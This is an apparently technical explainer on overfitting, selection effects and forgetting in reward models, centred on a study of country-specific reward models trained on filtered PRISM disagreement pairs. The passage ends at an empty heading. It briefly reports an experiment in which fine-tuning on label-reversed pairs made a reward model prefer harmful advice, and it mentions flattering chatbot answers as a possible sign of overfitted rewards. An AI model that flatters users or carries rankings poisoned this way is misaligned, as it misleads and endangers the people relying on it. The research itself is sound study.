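# Overfitting in reward models trained on small, filtered preference sets

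## What a reward model learns, and what filtering and overfitting mean

A reward model gives a numerical score to an AI system's answer. Developers train it on comparisons in which people chose the better of two answers, then use its scores in place of human judgement when they train or run a chatbot. They often use only some of the comparisons they have, selected by a rule called a filter. The filter may be meant to remove careless labels, save computing time, or make the model reflect one group of people. The remaining set can be small and lopsided, and a reward model trained on it may rank answers well in similar comparisons but get worse at predicting what people prefer in general. Researchers tend to call this overfitting, but the word covers at least three faults with different causes, and more data of the same kind reliably fixes only one of them.

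### From comparisons to scores

A reward model is trained on preference pairs, each made up of a prompt and two answers, one of which a person preferred. Raters often rank more than two answers at once, and developers then split the ranking into pairs. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which describes OpenAI's InstructGPT models, raters ranked four to nine answers per prompt, and a ranking of nine gives 36 pairs. Those 36 pairs share one prompt, so they carry much less information than 36 pairs from separate prompts would, and a count of pairs can make a small data set look large.

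Most reward models start out as language models. A language model turns a text into a long list of numbers, called its hidden representation, and a final layer converts that list into probabilities for the next word. To make a reward model, developers replace the final layer with a linear head, which is a second list of numbers. The model multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products to get a single score. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) write this score as r(x, y) = ⟨u, h⟩, where x is the prompt, y the answer, h the hidden representation of the two together and u the linear head.

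Training adjusts the head and usually the network underneath it, but much of what a reward model can detect in a text comes from the language model it was built from. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built reward models from several language models and trained them on several sets of preference data. On mathematics, those built from a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) beat those built from Llama models ten times the size. The choice of preference data showed no clear effect on the mathematics results.

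In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers adjust a chatbot so that its answers get higher scores from the reward model. In best-of-N sampling, the chatbot writes N answers and the user sees the one with the top score. Developers also use reward models to filter data, including preference data for other reward models. Flaws in the scores affect all three uses. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) suggest that wordy and flattering chatbot answers may be signs of an overfitted reward model, though they say the source of this behaviour remains unclear.

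### The Bradley–Terry model

To get from choices to scores, developers need an assumption about how the two relate. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, in which the chance of preferring one answer depends on the difference between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic curve σ turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1, and equal scores give 0.5. Training then looks for the scores that make the average of this loss, over all training pairs, as small as possible:

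loss = −ln σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

In an invented pair, the preferred answer scores 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4. The difference, or margin, is 0.8. The model gives the person's choice a probability of σ(0.8) = 0.69, so the loss is −ln 0.69 = 0.37. If the person had chosen the other answer, the probability would be 0.31 and the loss 1.17. Adding 10 to both scores would change none of these numbers, so a score is meaningful only relative to other scores for the same prompt.

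Each training step pushes the model to widen a pair's margin, with a strength proportional to the slope of the loss, 1 − σ(margin). *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) infers from this that pairs with similar scores get the largest updates and confidently ranked pairs get almost none, which is true only of correctly ranked pairs. Pairs that the model ranks the wrong way round get even larger updates. The factor is 0.31 for a margin of 0.8, 0.5 for a tie, and 0.95 for a margin of −3. Training on a set of wrongly ranked pairs therefore pushes the model strongly away from what it had learned before.

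### Accuracy, and accuracy on what

Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the preferred answer gets the higher score. Razin and colleagues count a tie as half correct, so that guessing gives 50%. Unlike the loss, accuracy ignores the size of the margin between the two scores. If the margin on a wrongly ranked pair goes from −0.5 to −5, accuracy stays the same while the loss on that pair rises from 0.97 to 5.01. Some claims of overfitting rest on rising loss alone, which doesn't necessarily mean that the model ranks more pairs wrongly.

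More confusion comes from the choice of test pairs. Four sets matter here:

- the training pairs themselves
- new pairs that pass the same filter
- all new pairs from the same population, whether or not they would pass the filter
- new pairs from other populations, with other raters, prompts or styles of answer

Much higher accuracy on the training pairs than on new pairs that pass the filter suggests memorisation, which Verhoeven and colleagues score for each pair. Accuracy on new pairs that pass the filter is one form of in-group accuracy, and accuracy on all new pairs from the population is overall accuracy. If a filter's retention rate (the share of pairs it keeps) is 40%, then overall accuracy is 0.4 times the accuracy on the kept kind plus 0.6 times the accuracy on the dropped kind. Overall accuracy can therefore fall despite a large gain on the kept kind, if accuracy on the dropped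 kind falls enough.

The phrase "general preferences" can refer to either of the last two sets, and a result on one can't be assumed to hold on the other. In *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026) trained reward models for single countries. They worry that such a model might stop reflecting global preferences, but they measure overall accuracy on held-out pairs from the same country. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on labels from a weaker model and tested them on other populations, using data sets from other sources. With one method, a model trained on the HelpSteer3 data set scored 15.67 points below the weaker model on new HelpSteer3 pairs and 9.95 points above it on Anthropic's helpfulness data.

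*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, warns that a reward model can have high held-out accuracy and still fail systematically for a minority of raters. For example, a model that ranks 75% of pairs correctly for nine tenths of the raters but only 35% for the rest still has an overall accuracy of 71%.

### Overfitting, selection effects and forgetting

Overfitting, in the strict sense, means fitting accidents of the training pairs, so that accuracy falls on new pairs drawn in the same way. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives a minimal example with three possible answers whose true scores are 1, 0 and 0. The data compare the first answer with the second 1,000 times and with the third only once. Because human choices are noisy, the worse answer wins that single comparison with probability 0.27. Whichever answer wins, the loss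 keeps shrinking as the winner's fitted margin grows, and the data contain no opposite result to limit it. The margin therefore grows toward infinity, in the wrong direction if the worse answer won.

A selection effect occurs when filtering alters the relation between answers and labels, and so changes what the model learns. Forgetting occurs when a trained model loses earlier abilities during further training on narrower data. Le and colleagues suggest that one possible cause of forgetting is that further training shifts the hidden representation towards features specific to the new data. When they penalised this shift, a model trained on one helpfulness data set increased its lead over the weaker model on another data set from 0.60 to 4.41 points. This result fits their explanation, but the evidence is indirect and the penalty did not help in every case.

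An invented example shows how the three differ. A general reward model, trained on broad preference data, ranks 65% of pairs correctly on every test set. A developer trains it further on the 40% of pairs from one town that pass a filter.

| Accuracy, % | Training pairs | New pairs that pass the filter | All new pairs from the town | New pairs from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 65 | 65 | 65 | 65 |
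| Overfitting | 98 | 58 | 58 | 60 |
| Selection effect | 92 | 90 | 45 | 47 |
| Forgetting | 76 | 74 | 74 | 55 |

In the overfitting row, the filter keeps pairs at random, so new pairs that pass it look like all the others. The model has memorised its few examples and does worse on new ones. In the selection row, the filter keeps only pairs in which the townspeople chose the shorter answer, so the model learns to favour short answers. It judges 90% of new pairs of that kind correctly, but only 15% of the rest. Since pairs of that kind make up 40% of new pairs, its overall accuracy is 45% (0.4 × 90 + 0.6 × 15). In the forgetting row, the filter is random and there are plenty of pairs, but the townspeople ask only about cooking. The model gets better at judging recipes and worse at judging everything else.

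More data would help in the first case. Zhu and colleagues cite a standard result that, for a fixed way of drawing comparisons, the fitted scores approach the true ones as the number of pairs grows. This assumes that the labels follow the true scores. A filter that selects pairs by their labels breaks this assumption, and ten times as many pairs from the short-answer filter would only reinforce the model's error. A careful experiment therefore includes a size-matched control, a random subset with as many pairs as the filtered set. If a model trained on the control does well and one trained on the filtered set does badly, a shortage of pairs cannot fully explain the bad result.

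The three faults occur together in real training runs. For example, when a filter narrows the range of topics, forgetting can also lower accuracy within the town. Accuracy on the dropped pairs can help identify the faults. If the model has only lost an ability, its accuracy on those pairs drifts towards 50%, the level of guessing, whereas an accuracy of 15% is hard to explain unless the model has learned a reversed rule.

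Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, ran an experiment that comes close to separating the effect of narrow training from the effect of the labels. They took a strong reward model that ranked sound advice above harmful advice in all 799 test pairs, and trained it further on 1,000 pairs from one field with the harmful answer labelled as preferred. After training on medical pairs, it ranked the harmful answer first in 88% of test pairs across eight fields; after training on financial pairs, it did so in more than 95%. A control model was trained on 1,000 medical pairs in which both answers were sound and the politer one was labelled as preferred. It ranked the harmful answer first in only 9.5% of test pairs, though its average margin in favour of sound advice fell from 37 to 3. Narrow training alone thus removed most of the margin between good and bad answers,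 but whether the ranking reversed depended on the labels. Puri and Prakash reversed the labels by hand, but a filter that keeps only pairs whose labels contradict the model's own ranking also produces a training set whose labels are reversed relative to that ranking.

### Settings that affect the result

An epoch is one pass through the training data. InstructGPT's reward model was trained for one epoch because further passes quickly overfitted it, and *Command A* (2025), a report on a commercial language model, says performance collapsed on the second pass. However, Malik and colleagues used two epochs for eight of their 18 best reward models. The learning rate sets how far each update moves the model's parameters. Oh and colleagues tried rates from one millionth to one ten-thousandth. With few pairs, the choice of rate can matter as much as the filter.

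Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a way to train a large model further with fewer computing resources. It freezes the original weights and learns a correction to each chosen weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 entries, a correction of rank 16 has about 131,000 adjustable numbers instead of 16.8 million. This limits how a model can change, but drastic changes are still possible, since Puri and Prakash got their reversals with LoRA at rank 32. A random seed is the starting number for the computer's random choices, such as the order of the training pairs. Repeating a run with several seeds, as Oh and colleagues did with three per country, shows how much a result depends on chance in training, but not how much it depends on who the raters happened to be.

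### The PRISM data set

PRISM, the data set used for the country models, has a lot of that last kind of luck. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 English-speaking online workers, born in 75 countries, for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024). Most of these workers went on to hold conversations with 21 language models. They wrote their own prompts, often on values or controversial subjects, and rated up to four answers to the opening prompt on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded each rating as a score from 1 to 100, which participants could not see. In later turns, they rated two answers from the model they had liked best.

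Any two answers with different scores make a preference pair, so four answers give up to six pairs. Verhoeven and colleagues count about 57,900 pairs from 27,200 turns. Converting scores to pairs discards the strength of the preference. In the examples that Oh and colleagues print, one pair from Chile has scores of 94 and 93 and one from South Africa has 100 and 1, but the plain Bradley–Terry loss treats both the same way. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that the slider adds noise to each person's ratings, so a one-point difference may be only noise.

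The raters included 338 people born in the United States and 292 born in the United Kingdom, but far fewer from any other country. Seven others had between 47 (Israel) and 91 (South Africa), and the rest had at most 19 each. Kirk and colleagues found that even samples of 100 people gave noisy rankings of the language models. Oh and colleagues rightly split the data by person, with 85% for training and 15% for testing, so that no rater's habits appear in both sets. But this leaves the test set with fewer than ten people born in Israel.

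## Country-specific reward models trained on disagreements with a general model

In a study published in June 2026, Oh and colleagues at Stanford University and the University of Amsterdam trained reward models for individual countries. They left out the United States and the United Kingdom, the two largest groups of PRISM participants, on the grounds that these represent majority opinion. Seven other countries had enough participants for their own model: Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada.

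The study aimed to build reward models that follow a country's preferences without becoming skewed towards its most unusual ones. Its rationale was that many of a country's preference pairs teach a model nothing new, because a general reward model already ranks them as people there do. It therefore trained each country's model only on pairs where the general model disagreed with the rater. These models got much better at such pairs but much worse at the country's pairs as a whole. The study is mainly about a weighted loss that reverses most of this decline, and it reports the decline only as one comparison row among several.

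### The general models and their mistakes

The experiments used two general reward models. The smaller one, from the open-source chatbot project OpenAssistant, is built on the language model DeBERTa-v3-base. According to the *DeBERTaV3* model card, that language model has 86 million parameters in its 12 layers and another 98 million in the table that turns pieces of words into numbers. The larger reward model, Tülu 3 8B, comes from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and has 8 billion parameters, more than 40 times as many. Ai2's model card, *Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM*, describes it as primarily English.

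Each experiment used the same model to supply the filter's scores and to initialize the country model. The filter collected cases where that model disagreed with the raters, so the country model's accuracy on those cases was zero before training.

Oh and colleagues call the general model "global" and use it as a reference for mainstream preferences, though they don't assume that it is correct. The OpenAssistant model is a weak reference. Its documentation, *Reward model trained from human feedback*, reports that it ranked 59.07% of held-out pairs correctly on one set of answers to questions and 66.84% on summaries. The documentation also reports 99.85% on a synthetic set, but cautions that those pairs probably contain a surface pattern that gives the better answer away. On the test pairs from the seven countries, the model's accuracy averaged 58.55%, so it disagreed with the raters on about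 41% of them.

Some of these contradictions may reflect national tastes, but others are plainly errors by the general model. In one pair from Oh and colleagues, a Canadian asks how to start learning Japanese and whether they are too old. The general model gave 4.75 to an answer in which the chatbot says that it is 58 and has always wanted to learn a language, and −1.5 to an answer explaining that many people find Japanese easier than some other languages. The rater preferred the second answer, as most people anywhere probably would, but under the filter this pair counts as a strong case of Canadian distinctiveness.

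Oh and colleagues call such pairs in the test data "true country-specific" preferences. They add that this is only a working definition and that finding authentic cultural values would take ethnographic research. Accuracy on this disagreement subset measures how far a model has moved from the general model towards the raters, whatever caused the disagreement.

### The filter and its threshold

For each training pair, the filter takes the general model's margin m, which is its score for the answer the rater preferred minus its score for the answer the rater rejected. The Bradley–Terry model turns the margin into a probability, and the filter keeps the pair if that probability is below a threshold τ:

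keep the pair if σ(m) < τ

With a threshold of 0.5, the filter keeps only pairs with a negative margin, where the general model scored the rejected answer higher. Solving the inequality for m shows that a threshold of τ keeps pairs with m < ln(τ / (1 − τ)). For τ = 0.1 the cut-off is −2.20, so only strong disagreements remain. For τ = 0.7 it is +0.85.

Five of the pairs in the study's appendix show what this means in practice. All the scores come from the general model.

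| Rater's country and subject of the prompt | Score of preferred answer | Score of rejected answer | Margin | Probability | Kept at 0.5 | Kept at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, learning Japanese | −1.50 | 4.75 | −6.25 | 0.002 | yes | yes |
| South Africa, death penalty | −0.06 | 1.02 | −1.08 | 0.25 | yes | yes |
| Canada, a difficult coworker | 3.18 | 3.16 | 0.02 | 0.505 | no | yes |
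| Canada, Joe Biden's age | −1.54 | −2.66 | 1.12 | 0.75 | no | no |
| Israel, mowing a lawn | 5.79 | −1.93 | 7.72 | 1.00 | no | no |

The coworker pair shows why the threshold matters so much. The general model ranked the two answers as the rater did, but only by a small margin. The filter drops this pair at a threshold of 0.5 but keeps it at 0.7, along with every other pair whose margin lies between 0 and 0.85. For the OpenAssistant model, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 increases the retention rate from 40.82% to 58.45%. The added pairs are all mild agreements and make up about 30% of the larger set. The higher threshold therefore turns a filter that selects disagreements into one that mainly removes pairs on which the general model was confidently right.

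Oh and colleagues say that filtering makes training 170% to 280% as data-efficient. These numbers appear to be just the inverse of the retention rate. Keeping 58.45% of the pairs gives 171%, and keeping a little over a third, as the Tülu 3 filter did, gives about 280%. They measure how much data the filter removed, not whether the model learned as much from the rest.

### The weighted loss

The remedy is to let strong disagreements count for less. Each pair's loss is multiplied by a weight W, which depends on the general model's margin and on a setting β called the temperature:

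W = min(e^(m/β), 1)

loss = −W × ln σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

Here r is the score from the country model being trained, while m comes from the general model and stays fixed. A pair has a weight of 1 if the general model agrees with the rater. If they disagree, the weight shrinks as the disagreement grows, and a higher temperature makes it shrink more slowly.

Two pairs from the appendix show the range of weights when β = 1. A Canadian who asked whether Nietzsche was wrong preferred an answer in which the chatbot declined to judge. The general model scored that answer at −0.89 and the rejected one at 0.51. The margin is −1.40 and the weight is e^(−1.40) = 0.25, so this pair counts a quarter as much as an ordinary one. A South African who asked for a poem about family relationships preferred a poem that the general model scored at 1.18 over one that it scored at 1.46. This disagreement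 is mild, with a margin of −0.28 and a weight of e^(−0.28) = 0.76.

The effect on training is larger than the weights alone suggest. Under the plain loss, the gradient with respect to a pair's margin m has size 1 − σ(m), so the most wrongly ranked pairs have the largest gradients. At the first step, the country model still gives the same scores as the general model, and the gradient is 0.80 for the Nietzsche pair and 0.57 for the poem. The weights reduce these to 0.20 and 0.43, which makes the poem's gradient the larger one. When β = 1, the weighted gradient for a disagreement is e^m × (1 − σ(m)) = σ(m), the probability that the general model gave to the rater's choice, so the largest gradients come from near ties. The gradient for the Japanese pair falls from 0.998 to 0.002, and the pair has almost no effect on training.

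Oh and colleagues give two reasons for this design. They suggest that small disagreements are subtle but genuine cultural differences, while large ones contradict a strong global consensus. They also argue that some labels are mistakes, and that a label is more likely to be wrong the further it departs from the general model. Their examples from above the 95th percentile of disagreement include a reply about cheesecake that breaks off into program code and a rambling first-person story about a mother passing out on the couch at Christmas.

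The argument is plausible for broken answers like these, but it assumes an answer to what researchers studying cultural difference might want to find out. If people in a country hold a strong preference that the general model lacks, this loss suppresses that preference first. The weight also doesn't depend on how strongly the rater felt. The Canadian scored the two Nietzsche answers 92 and 52, but the Chilean pair about cheating in exams, scored 94 and 93, has a weight of 0.5, twice that of the Nietzsche pair.

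### Results on all pairs and on the disagreements

For each country, Oh and colleagues compared the general model, without further training, with versions trained further in several ways. "All pairs" is ordinary training on the country's whole training set. "Filtered pairs" uses a threshold of 0.5 and the plain loss. They also tried an inverse weighting, which gives every agreement a weight of 1 and gives larger disagreements more weight. Their own method, SCPO (short for the study's title), uses the weighted loss, with or without the filter. The tuned version uses a threshold of 0.7 and a temperature of 1.1.

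The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the seven countries. The disagreement subset here consists of test pairs on which the OpenAssistant model's preference differs from the rater's.

| Training | OpenAssistant, overall | OpenAssistant, disagreement subset | Tülu 3, overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (general model) | 58.55 | 0 by definition | 62.55 |
| All pairs | 62.12 | 27.37 | 62.86 |
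| Filtered pairs | 46.87 | 63.01 | 39.11 |
| All pairs, inverse weights | 56.62 | 46.70 | 61.78 |
| All pairs, weighted | 61.13 | 18.21 | 63.01 |
| Filtered pairs, weighted | 62.72 | 40.57 | 61.36 |
| Filtered pairs, weighted, tuned | 63.42 | 28.69 | 61.79 |

Training on all pairs raised the OpenAssistant model's overall accuracy by 3.6 points. Compared with training on all pairs, training on only the filtered pairs raised accuracy on the disagreement subset from 27.37% to 63.01% but lowered overall accuracy from 62.12% to 46.87%, which is worse than the untrained model and worse than guessing. With Tülu 3, overall accuracy fell even more, from 62.86% to 39.11%.

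The study describes the first of these drops as "slightly worse" performance, but a loss of 15 points is large when the general model started only 8.55 points above guessing. Oh and colleagues suggest that selecting only disagreements may destabilise training. For Tülu 3, they also mention possible overfitting due to the model's larger size, but they don't test this explanation.

PRISM is hard to predict, so an accuracy of 62% or 63% is better than it may look. In *PEBS*, Raj (2026) trained a reward model with 7 billion parameters on 21,474 PRISM pairs pooled from many countries, and it ranked 64.00% of pairs correctly for people it had not seen in training. That was about three points better than a model with half a billion parameters. The country models trained on all pairs were thus close to what a much larger pool of data gives, and the filter lowered their accuracy by far more than training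 had raised it.

The averages hide large differences between countries. The next table gives overall accuracy for each.

| Country | OpenAssistant, general | OpenAssistant, all pairs | OpenAssistant, filtered | Tülu 3, general | Tülu 3, all pairs | Tülu 3, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chile | 54.54 | 60.03 | 51.59 | 63.64 | 63.64 | 36.65 |
| South Africa | 64.06 | 61.80 | 39.62 | 63.35 | 61.45 | 35.83 |
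| New Zealand | 56.55 | 62.58 | 52.83 | 61.56 | 65.65 | 43.55 |
| Australia | 59.61 | 59.93 | 41.77 | 66.18 | 65.04 | 35.85 |
| Mexico | 51.64 | 60.93 | 52.88 | 51.64 | 52.19 | 51.91 |
| Israel | 63.03 | 65.96 | 39.67 | 62.68 | 62.54 | 33.57 |
| Canada | 60.40 | 63.58 | 49.71 | 68.79 | 69.55 | 36.42 |

With the OpenAssistant model, filtering lowered accuracy most in Israel and South Africa, where the general model had been most accurate, and least in Mexico and Chile, where it had been little better than chance. Tülu 3 shows the same tendency. Its accuracy fell 33 points in Canada, where it had been highest, and hardly fell in Mexico, where it had been barely above chance. This is roughly the pattern we would expect if training on disagreements reversed the general model's rankings.

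The weighted loss restored overall accuracy almost completely. On the same filtered pairs, it raised the OpenAssistant average from 46.87% to 62.72%, while accuracy on the disagreement subset fell by 22.44 points. Tülu 3's average rose from 39.11% to 61.36%, slightly below that of the untrained model. (*Multi-Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, an earlier manuscript of the study, gives 61.07% instead of 61.36%.) No method improved on the untrained Tülu 3 by more than half a point. Oh and colleagues give no table of Tülu 3's accuracy on the disagreement subset, but they plot it for six Chilean models, in which filtering is associated with high accuracy on the disagreements and low accuracy overall.

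They also tested some of the repaired models on GlobalOpinionQA, Anthropic's collection of survey questions with the distribution of answers in each country. They compared each model's scores for the possible answers with the shares of people who chose them. Average similarity across Chile, Australia, Mexico and Canada rose from 82.99 for the general model to 89.68 for the best SCPO models, although it fell slightly for Australia. They chose these four countries partly because SCPO had beaten ordinary training there on PRISM, and this choice favours the method. The comparison also leaves out the models trained on all pairs and those trained on filtered pairs with the plain loss, so it doesn't test whether the damage from filtering extends beyond PRISM.

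### Moving the threshold

Oh and colleagues trained OpenAssistant models at nine thresholds to see how strict the filter should be. They all used the weighted loss with β = 1, so the results don't cover the plain filter that caused the collapse. The figures are again percentages averaged over the seven countries.

| Threshold | Pairs retained | Overall accuracy | Accuracy on disagreement subset |
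|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.67 | 45.55 | 53.70 |
| 0.2 | 17.96 | 49.76 | 51.02 |
| 0.3 | 24.72 | 54.72 | 49.35 |
| 0.4 | 32.11 | 57.83 | 42.99 |
| 0.5 | 40.82 | 60.98 | 36.87 |
| 0.6 | 50.13 | 62.47 | 31.40 |
| 0.7 | 58.45 | 63.73 | 28.98 |
| 0.8 | 66.59 | 61.93 | 22.25 |
| 0.9 | 75.43 | 61.27 | 20.76 |

As the filter gets stricter, accuracy on the disagreement subset rises at every step, but once the threshold drops below 0.7, overall accuracy falls at every step. At a threshold of 0.1, the models score below chance overall, even though every retained pair has a weight below 0.11. The weights only determine how much each pair counts relative to the others, so once the milder pairs are filtered out, low weights no longer reduce the influence of the strong disagreements.

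Across thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9, results varied by 18 points, and at 0.4 and below the trained models did worse than the untrained one. This is hard to reconcile with Oh and colleagues' claim that their method is robust over that range. They attribute the losses at strict thresholds to a lack of training data. The sweep can't confirm this, because a lower threshold leaves fewer pairs and those pairs also contradict the general model more strongly.

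A second sweep fixed the threshold at 0.7 and varied the temperature β from 0.25 to 4. Overall accuracy peaked at 63.84% at β = 1.1 and stayed above 60% throughout. On the disagreement subset, accuracy rose from 18.57% at the lowest temperature to 37.91% at the highest, where strong disagreements keep most of their weight. New Zealand's accuracy peaked at 63.23% at the highest temperature, so the gentlest weighting may suit some groups better. Temperature mattered much less here than the threshold did in the first sweep.

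The tuned settings in the main results come from the peaks of these two sweeps. Oh and colleagues ran the sweeps on the test pairs and describe no separate validation set, so the tuned average of 63.42% is probably slightly too high.

### A random subset of the same size

A size-matched control can separate the effect of having fewer pairs from the effect of selecting them. For each country, Oh and colleagues drew a random subset with as many pairs as the filter keeps at a threshold of 0.7, trained a model on it with the weighted loss, and repeated the draw three times. Overall accuracy averaged 60.26% with the random subsets, compared with 63.73% with the filtered ones and 61.13% with weighted training on all the pairs. Removing four in ten pairs at random therefore lowered accuracy by less than one point, while removing the same number with the filter raised it by 2.6 points.

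On the disagreement subset, the random models reached 20.64% and the filtered models 28.98%, so at this threshold the filter helped on both measures. Oh and colleagues conclude that selecting pairs that diverge from the global consensus caused the improvement. But about 30% of the selected pairs are mild agreements, and they make up an even larger share of the total weight because each has a weight of 1 and every disagreement has less. The filter may equally well have helped by removing pairs that the general model already ranked with confidence.

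The control was run only at this one retention rate and only with the weighted loss. The collapse happened at a threshold of 0.5 with the plain loss, and nobody trained a model on a random subset under those conditions, so it is unclear exactly how much of the 15-point drop came from having fewer pairs and how much from having different ones. Random removal did little harm at 58.45% retention, so a shortage of pairs seems unlikely to be the main cause, though the harm could be greater at 41%.

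One of the study's tables can mislead because it gives a retention rate of 58.45% for both an unweighted filtered model and the random control. The unweighted model's accuracies are identical to those in the main results, where the threshold was 0.5 and the retention rate should be about 41%. The appendix reports that about half the pairs remain for the OpenAssistant model, while *Multi-Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* reports about a third. The 41% figure is the most credible because it matches the share of test pairs that the general model got wrong.

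The earlier manuscript has no sweep and no random control, but it adds that the OpenAssistant models had the same limit of 1,024 training steps on the full and filtered data. If the runs reached that limit, training on 41% of the pairs repeated each one about 2.4 times as often as training on all of them. A random subset trained for the same number of steps would also have controlled for this.

### How much the test sets can show

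For the OpenAssistant models trained on filtered pairs, Oh and colleagues report a spread across three random seeds of 1.75 points or less in every country except Mexico, where it was 6.55. For Tülu 3, the spread never exceeded one point. The order in which the models saw the data therefore does not explain the collapse.

These error bars don't account for variation from who was in the test set, which includes only about ten people per country. Oh and colleagues don't state how many pairs these people produced, but we can estimate the number from the printed percentages. For instance, the general model's 51.64% for Mexico fits 63 correct pairs out of 122. The same method gives about 462 test pairs for Chile and between 281 and 411 for each of the other five countries. The exact numbers should be available from the published code.

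With 122 independent pairs, an accuracy of 60% has a 95% margin of error of about nine points. The real uncertainty is larger because many pairs share a prompt and all of them come from so few people. The abstract's claim of gains of "up to 7 points" seems to come from Mexico, where filtering and weighting raised accuracy from 60.93% to 67.65%, a difference of about eight of the 122 pairs. Mexico also accounts for a third of the gap between the filtered models and the random control, because the average counts each country equally regardless of the size of its test set.

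The averages over seven countries are steadier, with a margin of error of about two points if the pairs were independent. A drop of 15 or 24 points far exceeds that, and it appears with two very different models. The differences among the better methods are less certain. Filtering at 0.5 with the weighted loss and β = 1 gives 62.72% in the main results but 60.98% in the sweep, although the stated settings are the same. This unexplained gap of 1.7 points is larger than the 0.6 points by which the method beat ordinary training on all pairs.

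All the conversations were in English, including those with people in Chile, Mexico and Israel. Oh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to preferences expressed in Spanish or Hebrew, and that a national average can hide the preferences of minorities within a country.

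## Why the filtered country models lost overall accuracy

Training on filtered pairs could have lowered overall accuracy for three reasons. The filter may have left so few pairs that the country models memorised their accidental features. The remaining labels all contradicted the general model, so the country models may have learned to contradict it everywhere. The further training may also have weakened the general model's existing abilities, regardless of the labels. Oh and colleagues ran no experiment that separates these causes, but most of what can be inferred from their tables suggests that the labels were the cause. The splits, reversal rates and pair counts that follow are derived from those tables and do not appear in the study.

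### A rule that fits every kept pair

Suppose a country's raters label 100 pairs and the general model agrees with them on 60. A filter with a threshold of 0.5 drops those 60 and keeps the other 40. Reversing the general model's ranking every time fits all 40 training pairs, but it is only 40% accurate on the full 100. This rule would also score 100% on new pairs that pass the filter, so the filtered data provide no way to tell it from real knowledge of the country's tastes.

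The rule is also easy to learn. The country model starts as a copy of the general model, and changing the sign of every weight in its linear head would reverse all its rankings. That change alone would make it fit its whole training set.

Now let g be the share of pairs on which the general model agrees with the raters, and suppose that the country model reverses a share f of the general model's rankings, regardless of what the raters think. Its overall accuracy is then

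g(1 − f) + (1 − g)f = g − f(2g − 1)

Reversing the general model's predictions lowers accuracy more when that model was more accurate to begin with. The OpenAssistant model's accuracy in Mexico, g, is 0.5164, so reversing every prediction would lower it by only 3 points. In Israel, g is 0.6303, and the drop would be 26 points. This explains why filtering reduced accuracy most in countries where the general model had been most accurate.

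For Tülu 3, the filtered models' average accuracy was close to what a complete reversal of the general model's choices would produce. The general model averaged 62.55%, so reversing every choice would give 37.45%, and the filtered models averaged 39.11%. The two figures nearly match in Chile (36.36% for the reversal and 36.65% for the filtered model) but are further apart in Canada (31.21% and 36.42%).

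Models with the same overall accuracy can make different predictions. Canada's 36.42% could come from a model that ranks 8% of the agreeing pairs and 100% of the disagreements correctly, or from one that ranks 30% and 50% correctly. In Israel, the filtered Tülu 3 scored 33.57%, below the 37.32% that an exact opposite of the general model would score, so it must also have ranked at least a tenth of the disagreements incorrectly. Mexico's accuracy is uninformative because the general model, its opposite and random guessing would all score about 50% there.

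### Splitting accuracy into agreements and disagreements

For the OpenAssistant models we can go further, because the study gives their accuracy on the disagreement subset. Call this d, and let a be the accuracy on the agreeing pairs, where the general model ranks the answers as the rater did. Then

overall accuracy = g × a + (1 − g) × d

and therefore

a = (overall accuracy − (1 − g) × d) / g

In Israel, the filtered model had an overall accuracy of 39.67% and ranked 73.65% of the disagreements correctly, so its accuracy on agreeing pairs was (39.67 − 0.3697 × 73.65) / 0.6303 = 19.7%. For the model trained on all pairs, it was (65.96 − 0.3697 × 22.54) / 0.6303 = 91.4%. In Chile, accuracy on agreeing pairs was (51.59 − 0.4546 × 57.94) / 0.5454 = 46.3% for the filtered model and (60.03 − 0.4546 × 25.55) / 0.5454 = 88.8% for the model trained on all pairs.

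The calculation assumes that both of the study's tables use the same test pairs, and the percentages support this. Israel's figures fit 284 test pairs, with 179 agreements and 105 disagreements, and Chile's fit 252 agreements and 210 disagreements. The agreements and disagreements add up to the total in every country except New Zealand, where one pair is left over, perhaps because of a tie.

The next table shows the percentage of pairs ranked correctly. The columns for disagreements come from the study, and those for agreeing pairs are derived.

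| Country | Agreeing pairs, trained on all | Agreeing pairs, filtered | Disagreements, trained on all | Disagreements, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chile | 88.8 | 46.3 | 25.6 | 57.9 |
| South Africa | 82.0 | 27.2 | 25.7 | 61.7 |
| New Zealand | 87.4 | 48.3 | 30.3 | 58.7 |
| Australia | 83.9 | 29.9 | 24.5 | 59.2 |
| Mexico | 85.7 | 36.3 | 34.5 | 70.6 |
| Israel | 91.4 | 19.7 | 22.5 | 73.7 |
| Canada | 86.6 | 43.5 | 28.5 | 59.2 |
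| Average | 86.6 | 35.9 | 27.4 | 63.0 |

The general model would score 100% on the agreements and 0% on the disagreements, so the table also shows how often the filtered models reversed its rankings. On average, they reversed 64% of its rankings where the rater agreed with it and 63% where the rater disagreed. They had learned to contradict the general model without learning to tell which of its rankings the rater would reject.

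Models trained on all pairs reversed the general model's choice on only 13% of the pairs where it agreed with the rater and 27% of the pairs where it disagreed. Part of this difference would appear even if training disturbed the scores at random, because the general model tends to be less confident when it disagrees with the rater, and small disturbances would reverse more of those choices. The retention rates in the threshold sweep show that its preferred response had a probability above 0.9 on about 42% of the agreements but only 26% of the disagreements. The filtered models did not reverse disagreements at a higher rate than agreements.

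### Why memorised noise would stop near 50%

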